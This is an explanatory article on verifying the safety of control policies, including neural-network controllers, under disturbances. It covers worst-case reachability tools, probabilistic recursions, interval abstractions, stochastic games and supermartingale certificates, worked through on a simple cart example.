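### Bounding a neural network

A small network can compute the cart's policy:

$$\pi(x) = 0.5\max(0,-x) - 0.5\max(0,x)$$

It has two neurons of the common type called ReLU, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Over the interval from −r to r, the graph of max(0, x) lies below the line 0.5(x + r) and above the line αx, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The other neuron has mirror-image bounds. With α = 0.5, substituting all these lines into the formula for π gives

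$$-0.5x - 0.25r \ \le\ \pi(x)\ \le\ -0.5x + 0.25r$$

These bounds still depend on x, so most of x cancels when we add x to them, and the next position is within 0.75r + 0.5 of the middle. For a network with many layers, a program passes linear bounds like these from one layer to the next.

It also helps to split the interval into pieces at most half a meter wide and treat each piece separately. Even the crude method that drops the link between x and u then gives a usable answer. The table shows each method's bound on the cart's distance from the middle, in meters, when the cart starts in [−1, 1].

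| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Separate ranges for x and u | 2 | 3.5 | 5.75 | unlimited |
| Separate ranges, pieces of at most 0.5 m | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.44 | 1.58 | 2 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the slope well makes the bound exact here, which is why verification programs adjust slopes by gradient descent. Splitting at zero also makes it exact, since each neuron is linear on either side of zero. Real networks have hundreds of neurons and usually need both techniques. But splitting takes much more computation in high dimensions, since halving every side of a 12-dimensional box makes 4,096 smaller boxes.

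### How far the current programs get

Akinwande and colleagues combine these techniques in CLIPPER, a program described in September 2026. It puts upper and lower linear bounds on the nonlinear parts of f as well as on the neurons. The whole run then becomes one graph of operations whose inputs are the starting state and all the disturbances. CLIPPER first computes a box for each step, which is fast but discards the relationships between coordinates. If that is not enough, it expresses the bounds at the problematic step in terms of the original inputs.

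Where the bounds remain too loose, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It can split on the sign of a neuron's input or on the range of a state variable, at the start or any later step. It uses a gradient to estimate which split will help most. This procedure, called branch and bound, ends when the bounds prove every piece safe or the program finds a real counterexample.

The researchers tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural-network controllers. Four of the requirements turned out to be false, and for those they only compared how quickly programs compute reachable sets. These are the times in seconds for the other eight, next to three of the five rival programs:

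| System | States | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Simple car (Unicycle) | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | failed | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | failed | 20.0 | unsupported |
| Navigation, standard policy | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | failed | unsupported |
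| Navigation, robust policy | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | failed | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed | failed | unsupported |

The method most similar to CLIPPER is OvertPoly, which encodes the network and the dynamics exactly enough for an optimization solver but becomes slow as they grow. CORA is faster on the car and navigation problems, probably because it uses shapes that can tilt. CLIPPER reports upright boxes, which fit rotated sets badly. The smallest upright square that contains a square turned by 45 degrees has twice its area, and this extra area can be added at every step.

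These results provide little evidence about disturbances. Wherever the researchers specify the disturbance set, it contains only zero, except in the car problem, where a disturbance of at most 0.0001 acts on the rate of change of speed. The initial sets are also small. The car's starting position varies by 0.05 along each axis, and its heading and speed by 0.01. The competition mostly measures how well a program handles nonlinear dynamics and a neural network. It also did little to test neuron splitting, since CLIPPER's estimates always favored splitting states. Only 7 of the 500 neurons in the car's network had inputs that could take either sign in the initial pass.

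A braking problem from earlier work has a more substantial disturbance. A car must use a camera image to stop before an obstacle. A neural network generates the image from the distance and four disturbance numbers, each of which can vary between −0.01 and 0.01 at every step. An earlier team had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. In 120 hours of computation on a data-center graphics processor, CLIPPER and a simple braking-distance argument settled 1,116 of these, leaving 2,752 open. The system has only two state variables, so the difficulty comes from the size of the network and its image inputs.

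### Joining forward and backward sets

Excess accumulates with each step, so it can help to compute some steps forward from X_0 and the rest backward from the unsafe set or the target. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this for neural-network policies in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, computing most of the steps forward and the last few backward.

The disturbance affects the two backward calculations differently. A state is dangerous if *some* disturbance can take it into X_u, but good only if *every* disturbance takes it to the target. When these sets are approximated, the computed dangerous set must contain the true one, and the computed good set must lie inside the true one. With |w| ≤ 0.5, the cart could be off the track one step later if |x| > 3, and two steps later if |x| > 5. The forward set [−1, 1] overlaps neither region, which proves two more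 steps safe without computing them forward.

To enclose the dangerous states, the researchers' program finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate from which the bounds on f and π still allow a step into X_u. These values define a smaller box, over which the program recomputes the bounds and repeats the search. On a six-dimensional attitude-control system, the final boxes had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of those from an earlier method. For the good states, the program proposes a box, for instance from sampled states that reach the target, and accepts it only if a forward calculation confirms that every state in the box reaches it.

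Whether FABRIC is faster than the comparison method depends on the problem. The comparison method works only forward and checks both requirements in one run, whereas FABRIC needs a separate run for each. On the car problem, with 47 steps forward and 3 backward, FABRIC's two runs for the largest policy took 385 and 409 seconds, while the forward method took 2,928. Counting both runs, FABRIC was 2.2 to 3.7 times faster on the three car policies. On attitude control, it took about twice as long as the forward method. On the cart with a rotating weight, it took 17 to 26 seconds, while the forward method took 2 to 3.

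### When larger always means worse

None of these programs proved a requirement for a system with more than six state variables. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, from November 2026, proves requirements for systems with up to a thousand, but only if they are monotone. In a monotone system, raising any state variable or disturbance never lowers any part of the next state. Traffic on a one-way road can behave like this, since more cars now mean at least as many cars later.

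For such a system, the next states from the lowest and highest corners of a box bound the next states from every point in it. The cart under its policy is an example, because 0.5x + w increases with both x and w. If x lies in [−1, 1] and w in [−0.5, 0.5], the two corners give −1 and 1, without splitting the box. Even in a thousand dimensions, only two corners need to be evaluated. The method also requires that raising any coordinates of an unsafe state never makes it safe. Traffic density that is unsafe above a threshold meets this condition, but a track with two ends does not, because increasing a position beyond the lower end can bring it back onto the track.

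One method trains a network as a barrier function, which is low on the initial states, high on the unsafe ones, and cannot rise from the low level to the high one along a trajectory. A monotone system with an unsafe set of this form is safe under all disturbances exactly when a monotone barrier function exists. Because the function and the system are both monotone, checking the corners of finitely many boxes is enough, and the resulting safety proof holds for all time. Conditions that span K steps allow the function to rise temporarily. On a two-segment road, verification required 103,000 boxes with a one-step condition and four with K = 100.

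Their largest test with a disturbance is a road of 1,000 segments. The inflow w can take any value from 0 to 7.5 at each step, every segment starts with a density of at most 5, and a density above 40 anywhere is unsafe. Training and checking took 542 seconds and 151,001 calls to the simulator. Of two general-purpose methods, one did not finish in 12 hours and the other ran out of memory. (The paper also has a result for 13,659 state variables, but there the input is an action that a trained controller chooses.)

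The road problem is easier than its size suggests. In the model, a segment with density q can pass on 15(1 − e^(−0.07q)) units of traffic, which equals the maximum inflow of 7.5 when q is about 9.9. If every segment has this density and the inflow is at its maximum, nothing changes from one step to the next. By monotonicity, if every segment starts at or below 9.9, every segment stays there, far below 40, and one evaluation of f is enough to prove this. The researchers' method had only a simulator and did not use the formula, but the methods it was compared with did not use monotonicity, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of that assumption.

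The paper notes that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the resulting bounds can be loose, so a proof may fail even when the system is safe.

### One bad sequence

Bertsekas and Rhodes call it "pessimistic" to treat nature as an adversary. The main objection to worst-case verification is that it can reject a good policy because of a disturbance sequence that would never occur in practice.

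Suppose the cart starts at x_0 = 1 and pushes can be as large as 1.05 meters. Four pushes of 1.05 to the right take it to 2.03, just off the track, so the policy fails the worst-case test for four steps. If the pushes are independent and uniformly distributed between −1.05 and 1.05, the probability of leaving the track within those four steps is about 1 in 7.6 million. Many engineers would accept that risk, especially if the alternative is a slower machine or a much stronger motor.

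The tiny probability depends on the pushes being independent. Suppose instead that the wind holds steady, so that all four pushes are equal, and their common value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. Each push on its own has the same distribution as before, but the cart now leaves the track whenever the push exceeds 1.033 meters. This has a probability of 0.8%, about 60,000 times higher than with independent pushes. A sequence that is extremely unlikely under one model of the wind can be much more likely under another, and the worst-case test finds it without anyone having to pick the right model.

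A verifier who knows something about sequences can put that knowledge into the model. Suppose pushes of more than 0.5 meters never occur more than twice in a row. We add a count of consecutive strong pushes to the state, and when it reaches two, we limit the next push to 0.5 meters. The worst pattern is then two strong pushes followed by a weaker one, repeated indefinitely. The cart never gets more than 1.95 meters from the middle, so the same policy passes with no time limit.

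Worst-case verification is only as reliable as the bounds on the disturbance. If the set W is too small, it leaves out real disturbances, and if it is too large, good policies fail verification. Choosing W from recorded data reintroduces statistical error. The result is also only pass or fail. A policy that fails once in 7.6 million runs violates the worst-case claim just as one that fails in every run does, and telling them apart requires probabilities for w.

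## Computing the probability of failure when the distribution is known

If the distribution of w is known, a verifier can compute how likely a policy is to fail, instead of only checking whether it can fail. This suits most real machines because their users tolerate rare failures. For example, users would accept a heating system that lets a room get too cold once a year, but not one that does so every night. Computing a probability also suits disturbances with no sharp limit, such as wind, because a distribution can include gusts of every strength while giving the implausibly strong ones almost no probability.

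In this section the cart's pushes are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 meters. About 4.6% of them exceed one meter in either direction, the largest push for which the whole track is a robust invariant set, and 37% of ten-step runs contain at least one such push. Pushes can be any size, so the worst-case claim is false for this cart at any horizon. But a cart that starts in the middle leaves the track in fewer than one in 200 ten-step runs.

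### The backward recursion

Let S again be the safe set, and let 1_S(x) equal 1 if x is in S and 0 otherwise. Multiply these indicators along a trajectory. The product is 1 if every state is safe, and a single unsafe state makes it 0. (The return in reinforcement learning is a sum, so good steps can make up for a bad one. In a product they can't.) The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so

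$$\Pr(\text{safe up to } H) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{H} \mathbf{1}_S(x_t)\Big]$$

Abate and colleagues compute this average from the last step backward. Let V_k(x) be the probability of staying safe from step k to the horizon H, given that x_k = x. For a fixed policy,

$$V_H(x) = \mathbf{1}_S(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_S(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big]$$

The factor 1_S(x_k) is fixed once we know x_k, so it comes out of the average. The remaining factors depend on x_{k+1} and on later disturbances. Because those disturbances are independent of the past, the remaining product has average V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) given x_{k+1}. Averaging this over w and multiplying by 1_S(x_k) gives V_k(x_k). After H rounds, V_0 gives the safety probability for every starting state, and the states where V_0 is at least 1 − ε form the largest initial set for which the probabilistic claim holds.

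We can also count failures directly. A run fails if the maximum, over all its steps, of the indicator of X_u is 1. The failure probability F_k(x) follows a similar recursion:

$$F_H(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X_u}(x), \qquad F_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X_u}(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[F_{k+1}(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big]$$

On every trajectory, the product of the safe indicators is 1 minus the maximum of the unsafe indicators. Therefore F_k = 1 − V_k at every step, and either recursion solves both problems.

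### Ten steps of the cart

With one step to go, the cart's next position is normal with mean 0.5x and standard deviation 0.5. For x between −2 and 2, the recursion gives

$$V_{H-1}(x) = \Phi(4 - x) - \Phi(-4 - x)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is 0.99994 in the middle of the track, 0.99865 a meter away and 0.977 at either end. The next round averages this function over another normal distribution, and the result has no simple formula.

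A cruder calculation avoids the integrals by ignoring the ends of the track. Without them, x_t would be normal at every step. Each step divides the variance by 4 and adds 0.25, so starting from x_0 = 0, the variance of x_t is (1 − 4^(−t))/3.

| Step | Standard deviation of the position (m) | Probability of being more than 2 m from the middle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.006% |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.035% |
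| 3 | 0.573 | 0.048% |
| 4 | 0.576 | 0.052% |
| 5 to 10 | 0.577 | 0.053% each |

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the failure probability is at most about 0.0046. Computing the recursion numerically gives about 0.0044. The sum is slightly higher because a cart beyond two meters at one step has about a 3% chance of being there at the next, in which case the sum counts the same run twice. From x_0 = 1 the sum is 0.0066, so the claim "for every start between −1 and 1" holds with ε = 0.7%.

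These figures are sensitive to the distribution. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 meters instead of 0.5, the same sum from the middle is 0.035, more than seven times higher. Rare failures come from the tails of the distribution, where a small error in the standard deviation matters most.

### The safest possible policy

If the policy is not yet fixed, we can take the best action in each round:

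$$V^*_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\sup_{u \in U}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{k+1}(f(x,u,w))\big]$$

Abate and colleagues prove that V*_0(x) is the least upper bound on the safety probabilities that policies can achieve from x. A policy that attains this bound from every safe state is maximally safe. A policy is maximally safe if it always chooses an action that attains the supremum. Such an action might not exist, because actions can keep improving without there being a best one. One does exist if there are finitely many actions. More generally, it is enough that, for every safe state, step and threshold, the set of actions whose value is at least the threshold is compact.

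The maximum shows how much of a policy's failure rate is avoidable. Suppose the cart's controller can choose any u between −1 and 1. The safest action before each push is to move the cart to the middle, or as close as the motor allows. Starting from the middle, a policy that always does this has about a 0.08% probability of failing within ten steps, less than a fifth of the probability for π(x) = −0.5x.

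Abate and colleagues test the method on two neighboring rooms, each with a heater, only one of which can be on at a time. Both rooms must stay between 17.5 and 22 degrees Celsius for 60 steps of ten minutes. It is 6 degrees outside. The temperature of room i follows

$$x_i' = x_i + 0.022\,(x_j - x_i) + 0.0167\,(6 - x_i) + c_i h_i + n_i$$

where h_i is 1 if its heater is on and 0 otherwise, and n_i is normal noise with variance 0.06. The heaters add c_1 = 0.8 and c_2 = 0.933 degrees per step. With both rooms at 20 degrees, each loses about 0.23 degrees per step to the outside, so some heater must run more than half the time. Switching is unreliable. A command to change mode works with probability 0.8, does nothing with probability 0.1, and puts the system in the wrong third mode with probability 0.1.

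The researchers computed the maximally safe policy and the starting temperatures from which it achieves safety levels from 50% to 97%. The set of starting temperatures shrinks as the required level rises. In simulated runs from random starts, most temperatures moved toward the center of the permitted range, and the runs that left it had started near its edge. In principle the best action depends on how many steps remain, but here it was almost the same at every step except the last few. Using the same policy at every step is therefore nearly maximally safe in this example.

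### Replacing positions with cells

A computer can't store V_k at every point of a continuous space. Abate, Katoen and colleagues, in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, replace the system with a finite abstraction. They divide the safe set into cells and choose one representative point in each. The probability of moving from one cell to another is the probability that the real system, starting from the first cell's representative point, lands in the second. One extra state, which the model never leaves, stands for everything outside the safe set. With the policy fixed, this model is a finite Markov chain, and the averages in the recursion become sums that programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute.

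Moving a state to its representative point changes V_k by at most Kδ, where δ is the diameter of the largest cell and K is a Lipschitz constant for V_k on the safe set. The recursion adds an error of this size in each round, so the total error over the horizon is at most

$$|V_0(x) - \hat V_0(x)| \le H K \delta$$

where V̂_0 is the chain's answer. To prove that the real system is safe with probability at least p, the verifier must find a probability of at least p + HKδ in the chain.

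This bound can require very small cells. For the cart, the formula for K multiplies the length of the track by the steepest change in the density of the next position as x varies, which gives K = 4 · 0.484 ≈ 1.94. With cells one centimeter wide, the bound on the error over ten steps is 19 percentage points, too large to check a failure rate of 0.44%. Reducing it to 0.1 points requires about 77,000 cells, each 0.05 millimeters wide, even though the system has only one state variable. The cells must be this small mostly because the formula is cautious, since the cart's V_k changes by at most about 0.06 per meter on the track.

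### Intervals of probability

Most newer methods put the error into the model instead of adding it at the end. Different points in a cell have different probabilities of reaching a given destination, so the model stores the interval from the lowest to the highest. A finite model with such intervals is called an interval Markov decision process, or an interval Markov chain once the policy is fixed. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) explains the model's guarantees using an imaginary adversary. After each action, the adversary chooses any distribution that fits the intervals, and it can choose differently at every step. If the policy is safe with probability p against the worst such adversary, the real system is safe with probability at least p.

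The cart is symmetric, so it is enough to divide the track by distance from the middle. Two zones, each a meter wide, give these intervals:

| From | To within 1 m | To between 1 and 2 m | Off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 m | 84.0–95.4% | 4.5–15.9% | 0.006–0.13% |
| Between 1 and 2 m | 50.0–84.0% | 15.9–47.7% | 0.13–2.3% |

In each round, the adversary puts as much probability as the intervals allow on the worst destination, then on the next worst, and so on. With one step left, the failure probability is at most 0.13% from the inner zone and 2.3% from the outer one. With two steps left, the inner zone's bound is

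$$0.00135 + 0.159 \cdot 0.0228 + 0.840 \cdot 0.00135 \approx 0.6\%$$

After ten rounds, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 5.5%. If the adversary instead minimizes the probability of failure, the result is a lower bound of 0.12%. The true value, 0.44%, lies between the two. The upper bound is high because the calculation always places the cart at the outer edge of its zone. With zones half a meter wide, the upper bound falls to 1.5%.

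For a nonlinear system, the intervals take some work to compute. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives a general method that divides the disturbance set W into pieces of known probability. For each piece, a reachability program computes a set containing every state the system can reach from a cell in one step. If that set lies entirely inside a destination, the piece's probability counts toward both the lower and upper bounds. If it only overlaps the destination, the probability counts toward the upper bound alone.

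They also show that intervals discard useful information. In their example, a piece of W with probability 1/5 always takes the system to cell 5 or cell 6, but which one depends on the exact starting point. Neither cell is certain to be reached, so both lower bounds are 0, and the interval model lets the adversary avoid both cells completely. The real system can't do that. Their alternative fixes the probability of the pair at 1/5 and lets the adversary choose only between its two members. The robust average is then

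$$\sum_{c} \Pr(w \in c)\,\min_{s' \in q_c} V(s')$$

where c runs over the pieces of W and q_c is the set of cells that piece c can reach. Each minimum is a short search through a list.

One test covered a fixed temperature controller for up to four rooms. With four rooms and about 20,700 cells, the guaranteed probability of meeting the requirement, averaged over 100 randomly chosen starting cells, was 85.7% with ordinary intervals and 97.5% with the new model. Essentially all simulated runs succeeded. The recursion took 6.8 minutes with the new model, compared with 1.1 minutes with ordinary intervals. On a three-dimensional vehicle model, where the method also chose the controller, the new model raised the guarantee from 47.9% to 70.7%. About 90% of simulated runs succeeded, so even the new model's guarantee can be well below a controller's actual reliability.

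Another saving is possible when each coordinate of the state has its own independent noise. The probability of landing in a box is then the product of one probability per coordinate, so the model can store intervals for the coordinates separately. Nazeri and colleagues report guarantees up to 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary intervals, and up to 23 times less memory. (They estimate the intervals from data, so part of the gain comes from having fewer probabilities to estimate.)

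### Learned policies

Abstraction is easiest when the verifier also designs the policy, because the policy can then take the same action everywhere in a cell. A trained network takes a slightly different action at each point, so the verifier has to enclose f(x, π(x), w) over the whole cell. This requires bounds on the network like those used in worst-case verification, and loose bounds widen the intervals.

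None of this is necessary if the environment has finitely many states. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines a trained policy with a finite Markov decision process to obtain a Markov chain, and the model checker Storm then checks properties such as the probability of reaching a given state. The policies are stochastic, so each transition probability combines the policy's action probabilities with the environment's response. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), the tool COOL-MC builds the chain for policies written by language models. It starts at the initial state, queries the policy in every state it reaches, and adds only the next states of the chosen action, so states that the policy never visits take up no memory. Storm can also compute the best probability that any policy could achieve,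 which serves as a reference in the same way as V*. These results have no discretization error, but they apply only to the finite model, and a robot's positions and velocities are continuous.

For continuous systems, a learned policy could instead stay within limits that an abstraction has already certified. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets each action in the finite model stand for a small ball of real actions, and computes transition intervals that hold for every action in the ball. This gives each cell a set of permitted actions, with a probability of success that holds however the controller chooses among them. In the paper, an optimizer chooses actions while the system runs to reduce energy use, for example, in exchange for a slightly lower guarantee. A neural network whose actions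 always fell in the permitted sets would have the same guarantee, and the verifier would not need to analyze the network.

Two recent surveys give reasons to doubt how widely abstraction can be applied. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early work that verified a simulated quadrotor with a neural controller and a laser range sensor, assuming linear dynamics. The survey calls the assumption that a discrete model can faithfully represent the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". This objection applies most strongly to models built without error bounds. If the transition function and the distribution of w are correct, intervals account for all the discretization error, but the guarantee is weaker or the model needs more cells. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026)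 object that the models can become too large. A requirement about the order of events, such as visiting one place before another, needs extra states to record what has already happened. The combined model can be exponentially larger than the original, which they say makes formal verification intractable for high-dimensional problems or long horizons.

### Random noise and an adversary together

Some disturbances have a well-measured distribution and others don't. A pilot may have good statistics on the wind but no idea what a nearby aircraft will do. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2013), in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, split the disturbance accordingly into a random part w and an adversarial part d. At each step the controller chooses u, the adversary sees the state and u and chooses d, and then chance determines w. For safety, the recursion becomes

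$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_S(x)\,\sup_{u}\,\inf_{d}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[V_{k+1}(f(x,u,d,w))\big]$$

This adversary represents a real disturbance, whereas the adversary in an interval model represents uncertainty about where in a cell the state is. For the cart under its usual policy, suppose d is a push of up to 0.2 meters in addition to the random one. From x = 1, this extra push can raise the probability of leaving the track in the next step from 0.13% to 0.47%.

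One step of a reach-avoid problem can be worked out by hand. The state follows v′ = 2v + u + d + w, where the controller chooses u and an adversary chooses d, both between −1 and 1, and w is uniform on the same range. The target is |v| ≤ 1/4. When 1/4 < |v| ≤ 1/2, the controller's best action is u = −2v, which cancels the drift. Without the adversary, v′ would then be uniform between −1 and 1 and would land in the target with probability 1/4. With the adversary choosing, say, d = 1, v′ is uniform between 0 and 2, which covers only half of the target, so the probability falls to 1/8. As |v| grows beyond 1/2, the controller can no longer fully cancel the drift, and the probability falls further, reaching zero at |v| = 5/8.

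Letting the adversary move last is pessimistic, since a real opponent might not see the controller's action in time, but it simplifies the mathematics. If the action sets are compact and the transition probabilities vary continuously with u and d, both sides have deterministic optimal strategies. If each side had to choose without seeing the other's move, the best strategies would generally be random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

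Their main application is a pair of aircraft that must stay at least five nautical miles apart for two and a half minutes. The state is the position and heading of one aircraft relative to the other. Each aircraft flies at six nautical miles per minute and can go straight or turn left or right at one degree per second, choosing again every 15 seconds. The wind is random, and the other aircraft's turns are adversarial. On a grid of about 715,000 points, the researchers computed the set of starting configurations in which the probability of coming too close is at least 1%. Outside this set, the first aircraft has at least a 99% chance of keeping its distance whatever the other pilot does, and a stored table gives the turn to make in each configuration. These percentages are numerical estimates, because the researchers left analyzing the accuracy of the grid approximation for the game to future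 work.

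## Bounding the probability of failure with supermartingales

A finite abstraction stores probabilities for every cell of the state space. Even for the one-dimensional cart, the standard error formula required about 77,000 cells to keep the error within 0.1 percentage points. A certificate replaces these probabilities with one function of the state. The verifier checks an inequality about a single step of the closed loop, and a theorem from probability theory then bounds the chance of failure over many steps. This bound may be far above the true failure probability, but the proof can be a few lines of algebra and covers every starting state.

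### From an average to a probability

A supermartingale is a sequence of random quantities M_0, M_1, M_2, … whose expected next value, given the past, is never above the present value. A gambler's money is a supermartingale if every game is fair or favors the house. If the gambler starts with 1 dollar and can't borrow, so the money never becomes negative, the probability of reaching 100 dollars is at most 1%, whatever the games are and however long the gambler plays.

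To prove this for any nonnegative supermartingale and any level λ > 0, freeze the sequence the first time it reaches λ or more. The frozen sequence is still a supermartingale, because a value that no longer changes can't rise on average. Its expected value after N steps is therefore at most E[M_0]. In every run that has reached λ by then, the frozen value is at least λ, and in every other run it is at least 0. So λ times the probability of reaching λ within N steps is at most E[M_0]. This holds for every N, which gives

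$$\Pr(M_t \ge \lambda \text{ for some } t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[M_0]}{\lambda}$$

To apply this to a closed loop, we need a function B that is nonnegative, is at least 1 on the unsafe set X_u, and does not increase on average from any state where B(x) < 1. B reaches at least 1 on any run that enters X_u, so the probability of ever failing from x_0 is at most B(x_0).

### A bound for a fixed number of steps

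The cart with normally distributed pushes has no useful B of this kind, since unbounded pushes eventually drive it off the track from any start. Over N steps, a weaker condition is enough. Let B again be nonnegative and at least 1 on X_u, and suppose that wherever B(x) < 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[B(f(x,\pi(x),w))\big] \le \frac{B(x)}{\alpha} + \beta, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Now B may rise on average where it is small, by up to β per step. The limit on β means that it can't rise on average as B approaches 1. Under these conditions,

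$$\Pr(\text{failure within } N \text{ steps}) \le 1 - \big(1 - B(x_0)\big)(1-\beta)^N$$

Let s_n(x) be the probability of staying safe for n more steps from x. We prove by induction on n that s_n(x) ≥ (1 − B(x))(1 − β)^n for every state x. The bound holds for n = 0 because s_0 is 1 on safe states and 1 − B(x) is at most 0 on unsafe ones.

Now assume it for n. If B(x) ≥ 1, the claim for n + 1 only says that a probability is at least some number that is zero or negative. If B(x) < 1, then x is safe, so s_{n+1}(x) is the average of s_n over the next state, and

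$$s_{n+1}(x) \ge (1-\beta)^n\Big(1 - \frac{B(x)}{\alpha} - \beta\Big)$$

The last factor exceeds (1 − B(x))(1 − β) by B(x)(1 − 1/α − β), which is not negative. Replacing the factor with this smaller product gives the claim for n + 1.

Bounds of this kind go back to Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*, which *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) cites for the standard safety rule. In 2004, Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas turned the idea into a verification method called "barrier certificates". The first version covered infinite horizons, according to *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo and colleagues, 2019). A finite-horizon version lets the expected value rise by a constant c at each step. The quantity B(x_t) + c(N − t) is then a supermartingale,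 so the failure probability is at most B(x_0) + cN. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) uses a limit that depends on the state, as the term B/α does here. It searches for polynomial certificates by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squares, which can't be negative. This makes the search an optimization problem that standard solvers can handle.

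### Ten steps of the cart again

The cart still follows x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, with pushes of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The function B(x) = x²/4 is at least 1 off the track. The average of (0.5x + w)² is 0.25x² + 0.25, so

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})] = \frac{B(x_t)}{4} + 0.0625$$

which gives α = 4 and β = 0.0625. From x_0 = 0, where B is 0, the failure probability over ten steps is at most 1 − 0.9375¹⁰ ≈ 0.48. (The version with a constant rise needs c = 0.0625 and gives 0.625.)

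With B(x) = x⁴/16, the average next value is

$$\mathbb{E}[B(x_{t+1})] = \frac{B}{16} + 0.094\sqrt{B} + 0.012$$

The square root doesn't fit the required form, so B/α + β must bound it from above. With 1/α = 0.9857, the smallest β that works everywhere is 0.0141, and the margin is smallest 45 centimeters from the middle. The bound on the probability of failure falls to about 0.13. The same function gives a bound of 0.19 for a cart that starts a meter from the middle.

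| Method, from x_0 = 0 | β | Bound on failure within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| B = x²/4 | 0.0625 | 0.48 |
| B = x⁴/16 | 0.0141 | 0.13 |
| B = x⁸/256 | 0.0078 | 0.08 |
| B = exp(1.3(x² − 4)) | 0.0043 | 0.048 |
| Adding up the failure probabilities of the ten steps | | 0.0046 |

The quadratic bound is about a hundred times higher than 0.0046, and the quartic one almost thirty times. Most of this excess comes from ordinary pushes. After one step from the middle, the average of x²/4 is 0.0625, while the chance of being off the track is 0.006%, a thousand times less. Nearly all of that average comes from runs in which the cart is about half a meter from the middle and in no danger. A steeper function gives these runs less weight, but one that is too steep rises quickly once the cart is away from the middle, and x¹⁰/1024 gives a worse bound than x⁸/256. The bounds are also too high because they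 apply a single β at every step, and that β has to hold at the least favorable state, as if the cart were always there.

A better choice of function can make the bound exact. Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues give the standard result that, over an infinite horizon, the probability of ever failing, as a function of the starting state, is itself a certificate. No certificate can be lower, so this one gives the exact probability. Over a finite horizon, the same is true of the failure probabilities F_k from the backward recursion, if we allow a different function at each step. But finding these functions means solving the original problem, so in practice one searches a family of simpler functions and accepts a looser bound.

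### Reaching a target without failing first

Searching for polynomial certificates works when f and π are also polynomials, but a neural-network policy generally isn't one. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues point out in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2022) that some simple, stable systems have no polynomial certificate of stability. They trained a neural network as the certificate instead.

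A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function B of the state whose expected value falls by at least some ε > 0 at each step until the system enters a target region. Because B can't keep falling forever, the system reaches the region with probability 1, and the expected time to reach it from an initial state x_0 is at most B(x_0)/ε. Here ε is a rate of decrease, not a failure probability. The certificate does not show which states the system visits on the way.

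Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added safety. Their reach-avoid supermartingale proves that, from every state in X_0, the system reaches the target without first entering X_u, with probability at least p. It is a continuous function B with four properties:

- B(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.
- B(x) ≤ 1 on the initial set X_0.
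- B(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set X_u.
- For some ε > 0, E[B(f(x, π(x), w))] ≤ B(x) − ε at every state outside the target where B(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

The proof follows B along a run until the run enters the target or B reaches 1/(1 − p). Since B starts at 1 or less, the supermartingale inequality implies that B reaches that level first with probability at most 1 − p. The steady expected decrease in B ensures that one of the two events eventually happens with probability 1, so the run reaches the target safely with probability at least p. The method can't prove p = 1 when there is an unsafe set, since 1/(1 − p) would be infinite.

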